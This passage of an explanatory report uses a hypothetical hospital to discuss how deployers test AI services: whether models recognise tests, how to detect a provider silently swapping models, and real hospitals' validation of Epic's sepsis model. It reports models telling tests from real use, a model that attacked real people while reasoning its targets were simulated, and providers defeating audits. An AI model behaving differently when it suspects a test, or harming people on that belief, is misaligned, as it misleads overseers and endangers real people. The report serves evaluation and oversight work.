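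Based on that result, the model would recognise at most about 14% of replayed conversations. If the same were true of the hospital's replayed records, about 258 of its 300 tests would still count, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.2%. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, so a current one might recognise more replays.

Souly and colleagues collected sessions in which AISI's staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for their own work. A model summarised the tasks, and the researchers reran them in a simulation where an AI played the user and supplied the results of the assistant's commands. They then showed models one real and one simulated session and asked which was the test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

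The same simulated environment was no longer convincing when Souly and colleagues used it to give models chances to sabotage safety research. All the models they asked could tell these sessions from real ones, and the models' reasoning often mentioned the high stakes. The researchers therefore distinguish awareness of being tested that comes from an unrealistic environment, which better simulation can reduce, from awareness that comes from the task. The second kind may be unavoidable when a test is about something that rarely happens in real use.

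An invented record might look like a test if it has a tidy history and a single conspicuous trap. This is a problem for the hospital's most informative tests, such as the long record with an old penicillin allergy buried in it. The hospital would do better to search its archive for real patients whose allergies were easy to miss. It will find fewer of these records than it could invent, and someone will have to remove the patients' names without making the records look artificial.

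A bad result also shouldn't be dismissed because the model suspected a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. If a vendor tells the hospital that a dangerous draft doesn't count because the patient was obviously fictitious, the hospital should ask what the service would do with a real patient whose record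 looked odd.

No model can recognise a random check of real letters as a test, because it writes the letters before anyone chooses which ones to check. But the hospital has to wait for awkward cases to arrive, and has to catch the bad letters before they go out.

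## Measurements of whether a service still runs the same model

A test result applies only to the model tested. Suppose the hospital gets 300 clean drafts in February, and in March the vendor switches to a different model under the same product name. The 3/m limit on the failure rate then no longer applies to April's letters, and the hospital may not know this.

Providers sometimes announce that they are changing a model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, give the example of Together AI, which runs other developers' models for customers. In January 2026 the company announced in its public changelog that it would send requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice the size. A hospital that buys a finished product would probably miss such a notice unless its vendor passed it on. In other cases, a fault degrades the service,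 or a seller knowingly delivers a cheaper model than it advertises.

### Faults that customers noticed first

In August and September 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one bug from 5 August to 4 September and another from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic opened the incident in early September, about four weeks after the first bug began, and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the causes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem had at first looked like normal variation. Chauvin and colleagues note that the problem affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its peak.

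Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic denying that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers could not check this denial, since a bug and deliberate cost-cutting can produce the same bad answers.

Users were again the first to notice when Claude Code got worse in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning and told users. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the model lost the record of why it was doing things. On 16 April the company instructed the model to keep its final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more.

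Anthropic's staff and tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and one showed that the length instruction caused a 3% drop. Fortune (2026) reports that by then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering.

None of these three changes affected customers who sent requests straight to the model, so a direct test would have found nothing wrong while the product built on it got worse. The hospital therefore has to run its tests through the same product that its doctors use.

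### Sellers that deliver a different model

The best evidence of deliberate substitution comes from unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models cheaply or in countries where the developers don't sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) at three of these resellers. They used a fingerprint test, which compares a service's answers to selected questions with the answers of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 answered more like GLM-4, a small open model.

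The researchers warn that a match does not prove which model is running or what the seller intended. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which trying to save money would not explain. Most of these resellers are also anonymous individuals, unlike a hospital's software vendor.

Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 84% on medical exam questions through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers, yet the fingerprint test identified the model correctly at all three. This result matters more for a hospital than the count of mismatches, because an identity check would have missed the largest loss of medical accuracy in the study.

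General benchmarks can also fail to reveal a substituted model. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A customer who used only a test of advanced science questions would have seen almost no difference, because the two models score within two points of each other on it. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o-mini scores 14% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 3%.

### Comparing two sets of answers

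Because a model's answers vary from run to run, one changed answer proves little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the problem into a standard statistical comparison:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts. They used 25 short passages from Wikipedia for the model to continue.
2. Collect ten answers to each prompt from a trusted reference copy of the model, and ten from the service.
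3. Score the similarity of any two answers to the same prompt by the share of positions where they have the same character or word fragment. Then compute: distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.
4. Shuffle all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets and compute the distance again. Repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, flag the service.

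Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 30% of positions on average. If the service runs the reference model, answers from different sources also agree at 30%, and the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6, or zero. If answers from different sources agree at only 20%, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4, or 0.2. The shuffling in step 4 shows how large a distance chance would produce, and the 95% cut-off sets the false alarm rate at 5%.

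In simulations, the test's median detection rate was 77% across the types of compression and watermarking tried. Compression stores a model's weights with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's open Llama models. Eleven differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Gao and colleagues disclose that one of them, Liang, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test.

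A different model is not necessarily worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two services only moderately predicted the difference in their accuracy.

### When the provider wants to pass

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) assumed, unlike Gao and colleagues, that a provider would try to defeat the test. They found that most of the methods they examined failed.

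A provider can hide a substitution by using the cheaper model for only some requests. When 20% of the answers came from a compressed version of a large Llama model, the comparison test flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag a service that had made no substitution. With smaller models, the test caught fewer than 20% of cases even when every answer came from the compressed version, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues had reported.

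Software trained to recognise a model's writing style separates unrelated models well, but it did no better than guessing at telling compressed models from the originals. Asking a model for its name reveals at most its family, and a hidden instruction from the provider can change the answer. Comparing a service's answers word for word with a local copy's doesn't work either, even with randomness switched off. Across 100 questions the answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

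A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. It can blame a low score on its settings if it keeps them secret. Even without such tricks, benchmarks may miss compression. For example, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its compressed version scored 77.8%.

That last result is partly reassuring for a deployer. If compression barely changes how well a model does the hospital's work, the hospital has been cheated on price but its patients are no worse off. The hospital would still need to test the model on its own difficult cases to know this, because the average difference can be small even when the difference for a few patients is large.

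The strongest software check that Cai and colleagues found compares the probabilities a service assigns to each word with those from a trusted copy of the model. It works only if the provider reveals the probabilities and the customer has the copy. Special hardware could certify which model is running, but only the provider can install it.

### Honest settings that look like substitution

Two honest companies can serve the same model and get different text from it. One may set a higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, while the other may discourage repeated words or add its own instructions. A simple comparison of the text flags any of these differences as a different model. If the tester raises the threshold for flagging until every honest company passes, the test may no longer catch the dishonest ones.

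Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, found a way to separate the two. Honest settings tend to make all of a service's answers a little more or less surprising to the advertised model. A provider that substitutes another model for some requests produces a few answers that are very surprising. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and gives each answer a score:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ usual variation in surprise

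The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gives it, and the surprise of an answer is the sum of the surprises of its words. The tester then finds the temperature at which the scores average closest to zero, which removes most of the shift that honest settings cause, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit for that count, the tester runs the advertised model under 16 to 19 honest combinations of settings and chooses a number that each would exceed at most 5% of the time.

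The researchers collected 143,955 responses from 26 honest endpoints and six substitute models. No honest endpoint set off a false alarm in more than 6.9% of simulated audits. When the researchers mixed in substitutes' answers to 10% of 200 requests, the method caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request types, with a median of 99%. An audit cost less than 16 cents and took a few minutes on a specialised processor. Two earlier tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues', caught nothing when their thresholds had to allow for the same honest settings.

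The test needs the right settings. When Mei and colleagues left out the settings that discourage repetition, the test wrongly flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits of short answers. A company that openly adds its own instructions to every request still failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A finished product such as the hospital's also adds instructions to every request.

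The method was worst at detecting the previous release of the same model, the substitute that most resembles a routine update. With short answers, it detected 33% or 42% of these cases, depending on who served the old release. With long answers, it detected 69% for one source and almost none for the other, even when a quarter of the answers came from the old release and the tester sent 400 requests. The study did not test complete replacement, which is how updates usually happen and should be easier to detect.

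### Marking the reasoning summaries

An auditor could mark a model's text in advance if the vendor cooperated. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the reasoning summaries that some services show customers, to avoid altering the answers.

Before the service starts, the auditor assigns each model a secret list of about 30% of the words and word fragments it can produce, then trains a small add-on that makes the model use them more often in summaries. To check the model later, the auditor needs only a summary and the secret list. If the listed words are no more common than they would be in another model's writing, a different model probably wrote the summary.

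With the false alarm rate set at 1%, the method caught on average 99.9% of substitutions for mathematics, 97.5% for general questions and 100% for programming. The tests used only small open models of at most 7 billion weights. Translating the summaries into another language and back cut the average detection rate to 79%. A provider that trained a substitute to imitate marked summaries could get up to 63% of its forgeries accepted.

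A pass shows only which model wrote the summary. That would be little help with Claude, because a different model writes the summaries. The hospital also could not set any of this up alone, because the auditor needs access to the models beforehand and the vendor has to run the add-on.

### What a customer can learn about a closed model

The comparison with published weights, the check on word probabilities and API-TAIL all require a trusted copy of the advertised model. No customer has such a copy of Claude, GPT or Gemini, so customers can only use the service's earlier answers as the reference, as Gao and colleagues suggested.

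Comparing a service's current answers with reference answers collected earlier can reveal that the model has changed, but it can't confirm which model the service runs. If the vendor had substituted a cheaper model from the first day, the reference answers would come from that model too, and later comparisons would show nothing unusual. When a comparison does detect a change, the text alone doesn't show whether the vendor updated the model, compressed it or introduced a bug.

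A customer can detect changes cheaply, however. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts where two first words of the answer are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature a model normally gives the same first word every time, but for these prompts it may give either one, and a tiny change to the model can make it settle on one of them. The customer finds such prompts by sending many very short ones three times each and keeping those where the first word varies. It then collects 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. To check for a change, it compares three new answers to each prompt with the reference.

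In trials with slightly altered open models, a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one 90% of the time. The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One was the Mistral replacement that Together AI had announced. The causes of the others are unconfirmed. Hourly checks would cost an average of 52 cents a year per endpoint, though the researchers had chosen cheap endpoints.

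The hospital cannot use this method because its product accepts only patient records and does not let the hospital set the model's temperature. A software company that builds products on someone else's model could use the method, and a hospital could reasonably ask its vendor whether the vendor does.

### A weekly rerun for the hospital

The hospital can instead keep a fixed set of test records and run them through the product every week. It would choose 50 real records from its archive, remove the names, and list what each letter must contain, such as an allergy, a dose or a stopped medicine. This one-time preparation would take 25 hours, at half an hour per record. Simple software rules can then check each new letter against its list.

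The records should be difficult enough that the service fails a few of them. If it never fails, a moderate decline may not show up for months. Running the records ten times before doctors start to rely on the service would give a fair estimate of its normal failure rate on them.

Suppose that rate is 5%, or two or three failures in 50. If the hospital sounds an alarm at seven or more failures, chance alone will set it off in 1.2% of weeks, or about once in 20 months. With 100 records, an alarm at 11 or more gives nearly the same false alarm rate. The chance of noticing a real change depends on its size:

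| Share of test letters that fail | Chance of an alarm each week, 50 records | Chance of an alarm each week, 100 records |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 1% | 1% |
| 8% | 10% | 18% |
| 10% | 23% | 42% |
| 15% | 64% | 90% |
| 20% | 90% | 99% |

With 50 records, the hospital would probably notice within a week if failures quadrupled. If they only doubled, it would have a 65% chance of noticing within four weeks, by which time the service would have drafted about 300 letters. These failure rates apply to the awkward test records, so they don't measure how many ordinary letters are wrong.

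A fault that affects only some requests is harder to catch. If 16% of requests were affected, as at the peak of Anthropic's trouble in 2025, and half of the affected test letters failed, the overall failure rate would be about 12%. The hospital would then have a 41% chance of an alarm that week. The tests are less likely to miss an intermittent fault if the hospital runs ten records each weekday rather than all 50 on Monday morning.

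The computing is inexpensive. Willison lists Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. If a record takes 20,000 tokens, and the draft and the model's reasoning take 3,000, one test costs 28 cents. Fifty tests a week cost $14, or about $730 a year. The vendor's charges could matter more, because 2,600 tests a year is a large number compared with 4,000 real letters. The hospital should settle the price of test drafts before it signs the contract.

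The hospital should also record the average length of the 50 drafts. Because the records stay the same, a sudden change in length suggests that something in the product has changed, even if no letter fails. This check might detect an instruction like the one Anthropic added in April 2026 before anyone noticed worse letters. If the drafts match last week's word for word, the service may be returning stored answers, in which case the tests don't measure the current model. One company in Gao and colleagues' study disclosed that it reused answers to similar prompts.

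After an alarm, the hospital can run all 50 records again the same day for another $14. Two false alarms in a row would happen about once in 7,000 tries. After a second alarm, a doctor should read the failed drafts, which would take about an hour, and the hospital should stop using the service for patients like the ones in those drafts until the vendor explains what changed.

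## Hospitals that test bought AI on their own patients

The weekly rerun is a plan for an invented hospital, but real hospitals have been testing bought AI on their own patients for years. US hospitals are probably the best documented deployers of any kind. Hundreds of them use the same product, so researchers can compare results between sites. Their electronic records store what the software predicted and what later happened to the patient, and university hospitals employ people who publish such comparisons. Since 2023, the American Hospital Association has asked hospitals across the country whether they test the models they use.

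Most of this evidence is about predictive AI, which turns a patient's data into a risk score, rather than software that writes text.

### A sepsis alert that missed two thirds of cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. Epic Systems, the leading US vendor of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

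In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's health system published the best-known test of this model. They used clinical criteria to identify which patients had developed sepsis during 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. There were 2,552 cases, or about 7% of stays. They then compared these outcomes with the scores the model had given before sepsis began.

Their main measure was the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it:

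AUROC = pairs in which the patient with sepsis scores higher ÷ all pairs

Suppose a patient with sepsis scores 8 and four patients without it score 2, 3, 5 and 9. The patient with sepsis scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie would count as half. A perfect model would have an AUROC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) notes that Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for this version. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63.

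The AUROC doesn't show how many alerts staff would receive, because that depends on the alert threshold. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709 (67%). Staff would have had about seven false alarms for each case the model caught. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model was not much better than chance.

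Doctors had also spotted many of those 843 cases. Only 183 involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so an alert could have given staff useful information in about one of every 38 flagged stays.

### Epic's objections

Epic replied that the study had set a low threshold for alerts, Healthcare Innovation reported. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more cases. The AUROC would have been the same, because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

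The disagreement over what counts as sepsis is more serious. Epic had identified cases by hospital billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic "isn't wrong" but called a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later hospital study using billing codes found an AUROC of 0.83. Both figures may therefore be accurate under different definitions of sepsis. Michigan's definition is closer to what a buyer needs, which is warnings about patients who are about to become seriously ill.

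### Alerts that followed the doctors

A second Michigan study, in 2024, found a more basic problem with the first version of the model, which used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could raise a patient's score because a doctor was worried, and then appear to have predicted the sepsis.

To test for this, the researchers counted only the scores from before treatment began. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing* (2024) reports that the software could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. The researchers needed only the times of the scores and of the doctors' orders, not access to the model's internals.

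Other hospitals had poor results too. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model in two county emergency departments (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). It caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and half of its alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had started.

The AUROC also varied within a single network of nine hospitals, from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. An average for the network would have hidden that the model was least reliable at the hospitals where patients needed it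 most.

### What the vendor changed

Epic released a second version in 2022, but the Michigan test may not have prompted it. An Epic spokesperson said in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) that work on the new model had begun in February 2021, before the first Michigan study appeared.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model multiplied each input by a fixed weight. The second combines many small decision trees, and Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own past patients, though vendors rarely let customers alter a model. Epic still sets the design and inputs.

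*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. It beat the first version at all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's figures were fair.

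The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases with no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (six hospitals) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

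A hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37. At 37, Michigan would have had fewer alerts but missed more patients.

The last column covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before their blood count was ready. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores until the blood count is ready, so Wong and colleagues left these patients out. If they are counted as missed, the share of cases caught falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan and to 54% at Emory. A hospital that processes blood tests slowly would lose more of the model's benefit, and it can't learn this from a vendor's average.

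The second version also seems less dependent on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or related tests, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found little or no drop when they counted only scores from before orders for antibiotics or blood cultures. But for Sepsis-3, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often request when they suspect sepsis.

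### One model, several scores

A hospital that knows its patients' outcomes still has to decide which patients count as having had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of the model for about five and a half months in 2024 at Mass General Brigham, a network of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US. The model scored every adult patient, but doctors and nurses didn't see the scores. The researchers then applied three definitions of sepsis to the same patients and scores. The AUROC was 0.89 with the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 with the one used for US quality reporting and 0.85 with the one used for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

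All of these definitions depend on what doctors do. Sepsis-3, for example, requires someone to have ordered antibiotics and a culture. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected therefore doesn't count as a missed case.

Whether a study counts patients or predictions can matter even more. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, or 96 a day. Most studies judge it on each patient's highest score, but staff have to respond to alerts as they arrive. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system.

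When the researchers judged the model by each patient's highest score, its AUROC was 0.86 and it gave six false alerts for each true one. When they judged individual predictions, checking every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. They also simulated a common remedy for too many alerts, silencing the model for eight hours after each one. The AUROC then fell to 0.53. Early false alarms could silence the model just before the patient developed sepsis.

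The model did better on individual predictions at other sites, with an AUROC of 0.84 at Mass General Brigham and 0.72 to 0.86 at the four health systems, depending on the site and how far ahead it had to predict. Those sites, unlike Tufts, had retrained the model, which may explain some of the difference, though the methods also differed. A buyer who sees only an AUROC of 0.86 can't tell whether staff will face six or 24 false alerts for each real case.

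### How far the example carries

Outsiders found a serious weakness in a product that hundreds of hospitals were using. They had black-box access at most, but they also knew their own patients' outcomes, which gave them the sample of real use that Srivastava's black-box tester lacks.

Local tests don't always find that a vendor's tool performs poorly. Patel and colleagues pooled 22 studies of Epic's predictive tools, covering over 2.3 million patients. The sepsis results are for the first version of the sepsis tool.

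| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Risk of death (end-of-life care) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure for deterioration was almost exactly right, but three of the others were too high by more than 0.1. A hospital could not have known from Epic's numbers alone which ones to trust.

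The Michigan team worked at a university hospital with its own data scientists, so it was far from a weak deployer. The model it tested was a narrow predictor that produced one number, and the patient's record later showed whether sepsis had followed.

Even a small hospital may have enough patients for a useful test. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.63 measured on 100 sepsis cases and 1,400 other patients has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the true value would plausibly lie between 0.57 and 0.69, well below Epic's 0.76. If 3% of the 60-bed hospital's 4,000 annual patients developed sepsis, it would have 120 cases in a year. At Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals, 102 cases were enough to narrow the AUROC to between 0.86 and 0.92.

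Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 patient encounters for retraining, so a small hospital would find it harder. Staffing is probably the bigger problem, because somebody has to extract the scores, choose a definition of sepsis, write the database query that applies it and check the query against patients' charts.

Counting alerts is much easier for staff at a small hospital because it requires no outcome data. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared nurses' reports of too many alerts with the number of alerts at 24 hospitals before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. A rising count gives a hospital a reason to investigate, though it doesn't show whether the model has got worse or patients have got sicker.

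### How many hospitals test

In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, about 65% of the 2,425 US hospitals that answered used predictive models. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) reports that 61% of those hospitals tested accuracy on their own data and 44% tested for bias, meaning whether a model works worse for some groups of patients.

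For 2024, ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, gives 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Setting these beside the 2023 figures suggests a huge improvement in a single year, but most of it comes from a change of measure. The 82% includes every hospital that tested at least a few of its models, while the 61% appears to count only those that tested most or all of them. ONC gives both measures:

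| Share of hospitals using predictive AI that tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, most or all models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, most or all models | 44% | 57% |

Only slightly more hospitals tested bought AI on their own patients in 2024 than in 2023, but those that did tested more of their models. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found nearly the same rise on the strict measure in a separate analysis of the same two surveys.

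*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) puts the strict figures for 2024 a little lower, at 65.6% for accuracy and 52.9% for bias. It also counted hospitals whose models were separate from the electronic record, which probably explains the difference. The paper included a third check, monitoring a model after its introduction, and found that 46.7% of hospitals did all three checks for most or all of their models and 32.6% did none of them that consistently.

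In 2024, 82% of hospitals said they had tested at least a few models for accuracy and 15% answered "don't know", which leaves only about 3% who said they tested none. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. The wording of the survey question may explain part of that steep rise. Still, a hospital that doesn't know who built a model is in a poor position to question the vendor about it.

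### Who does the testing

McDill reports that better-funded hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test for both accuracy and bias than hospitals that used models from outside developers. Hospitals that build models already have the data and the analysts, so this difference doesn't show that building models makes a hospital more careful. ONC reports that in the 2024 survey, larger hospitals, urban hospitals and members of multi-hospital systems were also more likely to test.

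The weaker hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of those in a hospital system. So fewer patients at the weaker hospitals are exposed to an untested model, but that number grows as the tools spread.

Belonging to a health system may also make a hospital's testing look more local than it is. The survey counts tests on data from the hospital "or health system", so a small member hospital can truthfully answer yes when analysts tested the model only on patients at the system's main site. In the network where the first sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, the result of such a test could have been badly wrong for some members.

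Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, argue that the hospitals least able to test AI are often those whose patients most need protection. They want vendors to supply ready-made tools for local testing, and they question whether a hospital that can't afford to evaluate a system safely should use it at all. Going without would be hard on small hospitals, which may have the most to gain from software that saves staff time. Supplying the tools seems more practical, particularly for a vendor like Epic that already stores both the scores and the outcomes. A hospital would still have to define a bad result for itself, or it might repeat the vendor's mistake with billing codes.

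### Generative tools

Hospitals have taken up generative AI much faster than predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) shows that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, compared with 69% for predictive AI. The share using generative AI tools integrated with the electronic record almost doubled, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

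Among the hospitals that used generative AI, 85% had tools from third parties, 61% had tools from their electronic records vendor and 29% had developed some themselves. Many had more than one source. The researchers think that "self-developed" mostly means adapting a commercial model, for instance by writing instructions for it. If so, even these hospitals depend on a model they can't inspect.

In 2025, 34% of US hospitals used AI to generate discharge summaries for patients, so the hypothetical hospital's drafting service is no longer unusual. About two thirds of those hospitals got the tool only from their records vendor. Switching to another service is difficult if it means losing the connection to the patient's record.

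The surveys contain much less information about how hospitals test generative AI. The 2024 questions on testing covered only predictive AI, and Richwine and colleagues give no testing rates for 2025. The 2024 answers still allow an indirect estimate. Based on figures from Everson and colleagues, about 23% of the hospitals that used both predictive and generative AI did none of the three checks on most or all of their predictive models. These hospitals may have tested their generative tools more carefully, but there is little reason to expect it. Hospitals that did all three checks were less likely to be using generative AI already than those that did one or two, and more likely to be planning to start within a year, perhaps because they were taking longer to test it.

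Published research doesn't fill the gap. Bielick and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies that evaluated language models in healthcare. Only 5% of those studies used real patient data, and 0.2%, or about one study, covered administrative tasks.

A letter is difficult to test partly because it has no single outcome to check. A patient either meets a definition of sepsis or doesn't, but two careful doctors could disagree about whether a letter should mention a minor change of medicine. The hospital could narrow the question, as it does in its weekly rerun, and check only allergies, doses and stopped medicines.

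The hospital can check a random sample of drafts against the patients' records, though this takes a doctor's time. The software can automatically count how often doctors correct the drafts, but that count depends on what the doctors notice, which was also the problem with antibiotic orders. If tired doctors corrected fewer drafts in winter, the service would seem to have improved.

### Whether testing changed a decision

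Hospitals reported all the survey figures themselves. About half of them responded in 2024, usually through the person who knew most about their IT. Huang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to respond. The researchers gave more weight to the hospitals of these kinds that did, but weighting can't correct for a hospital that stayed silent because it had nothing to report. A hospital can also say that it evaluated a model whether an analyst spent an afternoon on the evaluation or a team spent six months.

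Above all, the answers don't show what hospitals did with the results. In 2024, 66% said a committee or task force for predictive AI was among those accountable for evaluation, but the published figures don't include how many of these committees ever rejected a model.

The sepsis model's history suggests that hospitals may keep using a model for some time after a bad test result. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, over four years after the first Michigan study and nearly three years after its replacement came out. Some may have had better results locally or lacked the time to switch.

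Wong and colleagues write that all four of their health systems, including Michigan, used the first version to trigger alerts until they installed the second. Michigan's data on the second version begin in November 2024, more than three years after the university's own researchers published the AUROC of 0.63 for the first.

This doesn't prove Michigan ignored its own findings. Guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, and a weak alert may be better than none. The hospital may also have changed the threshold or limited who received the alerts. Wong and colleagues say they couldn't test both versions silently because the sites depended on them for patient care. A hospital that depends on a model this way can measure its failures accurately and still feel unable to switch it off.

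Mass General Brigham tested the second version before its doctors had come to rely on it, when refusing it would have been much easier. Dutta and colleagues don't report whether the network later adopted it.

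## What vendors' documents and certificates are worth

Mass General Brigham ran the sepsis model for months before its doctors saw any of its scores. A 60-bed hospital choosing a drafting service will probably have to decide sooner, using whatever the vendor sends. That may be a report on the model, a list of certificates and a contract. These are all attestations, but they differ in what they cover and who has checked them.

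| Kind of attestation | What it covers | Who checks it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a model, such as a system card or risk report | Test results and the vendor's assessment of the dangers | The vendor, and sometimes a reviewer it invites | The product built on the model may behave differently |
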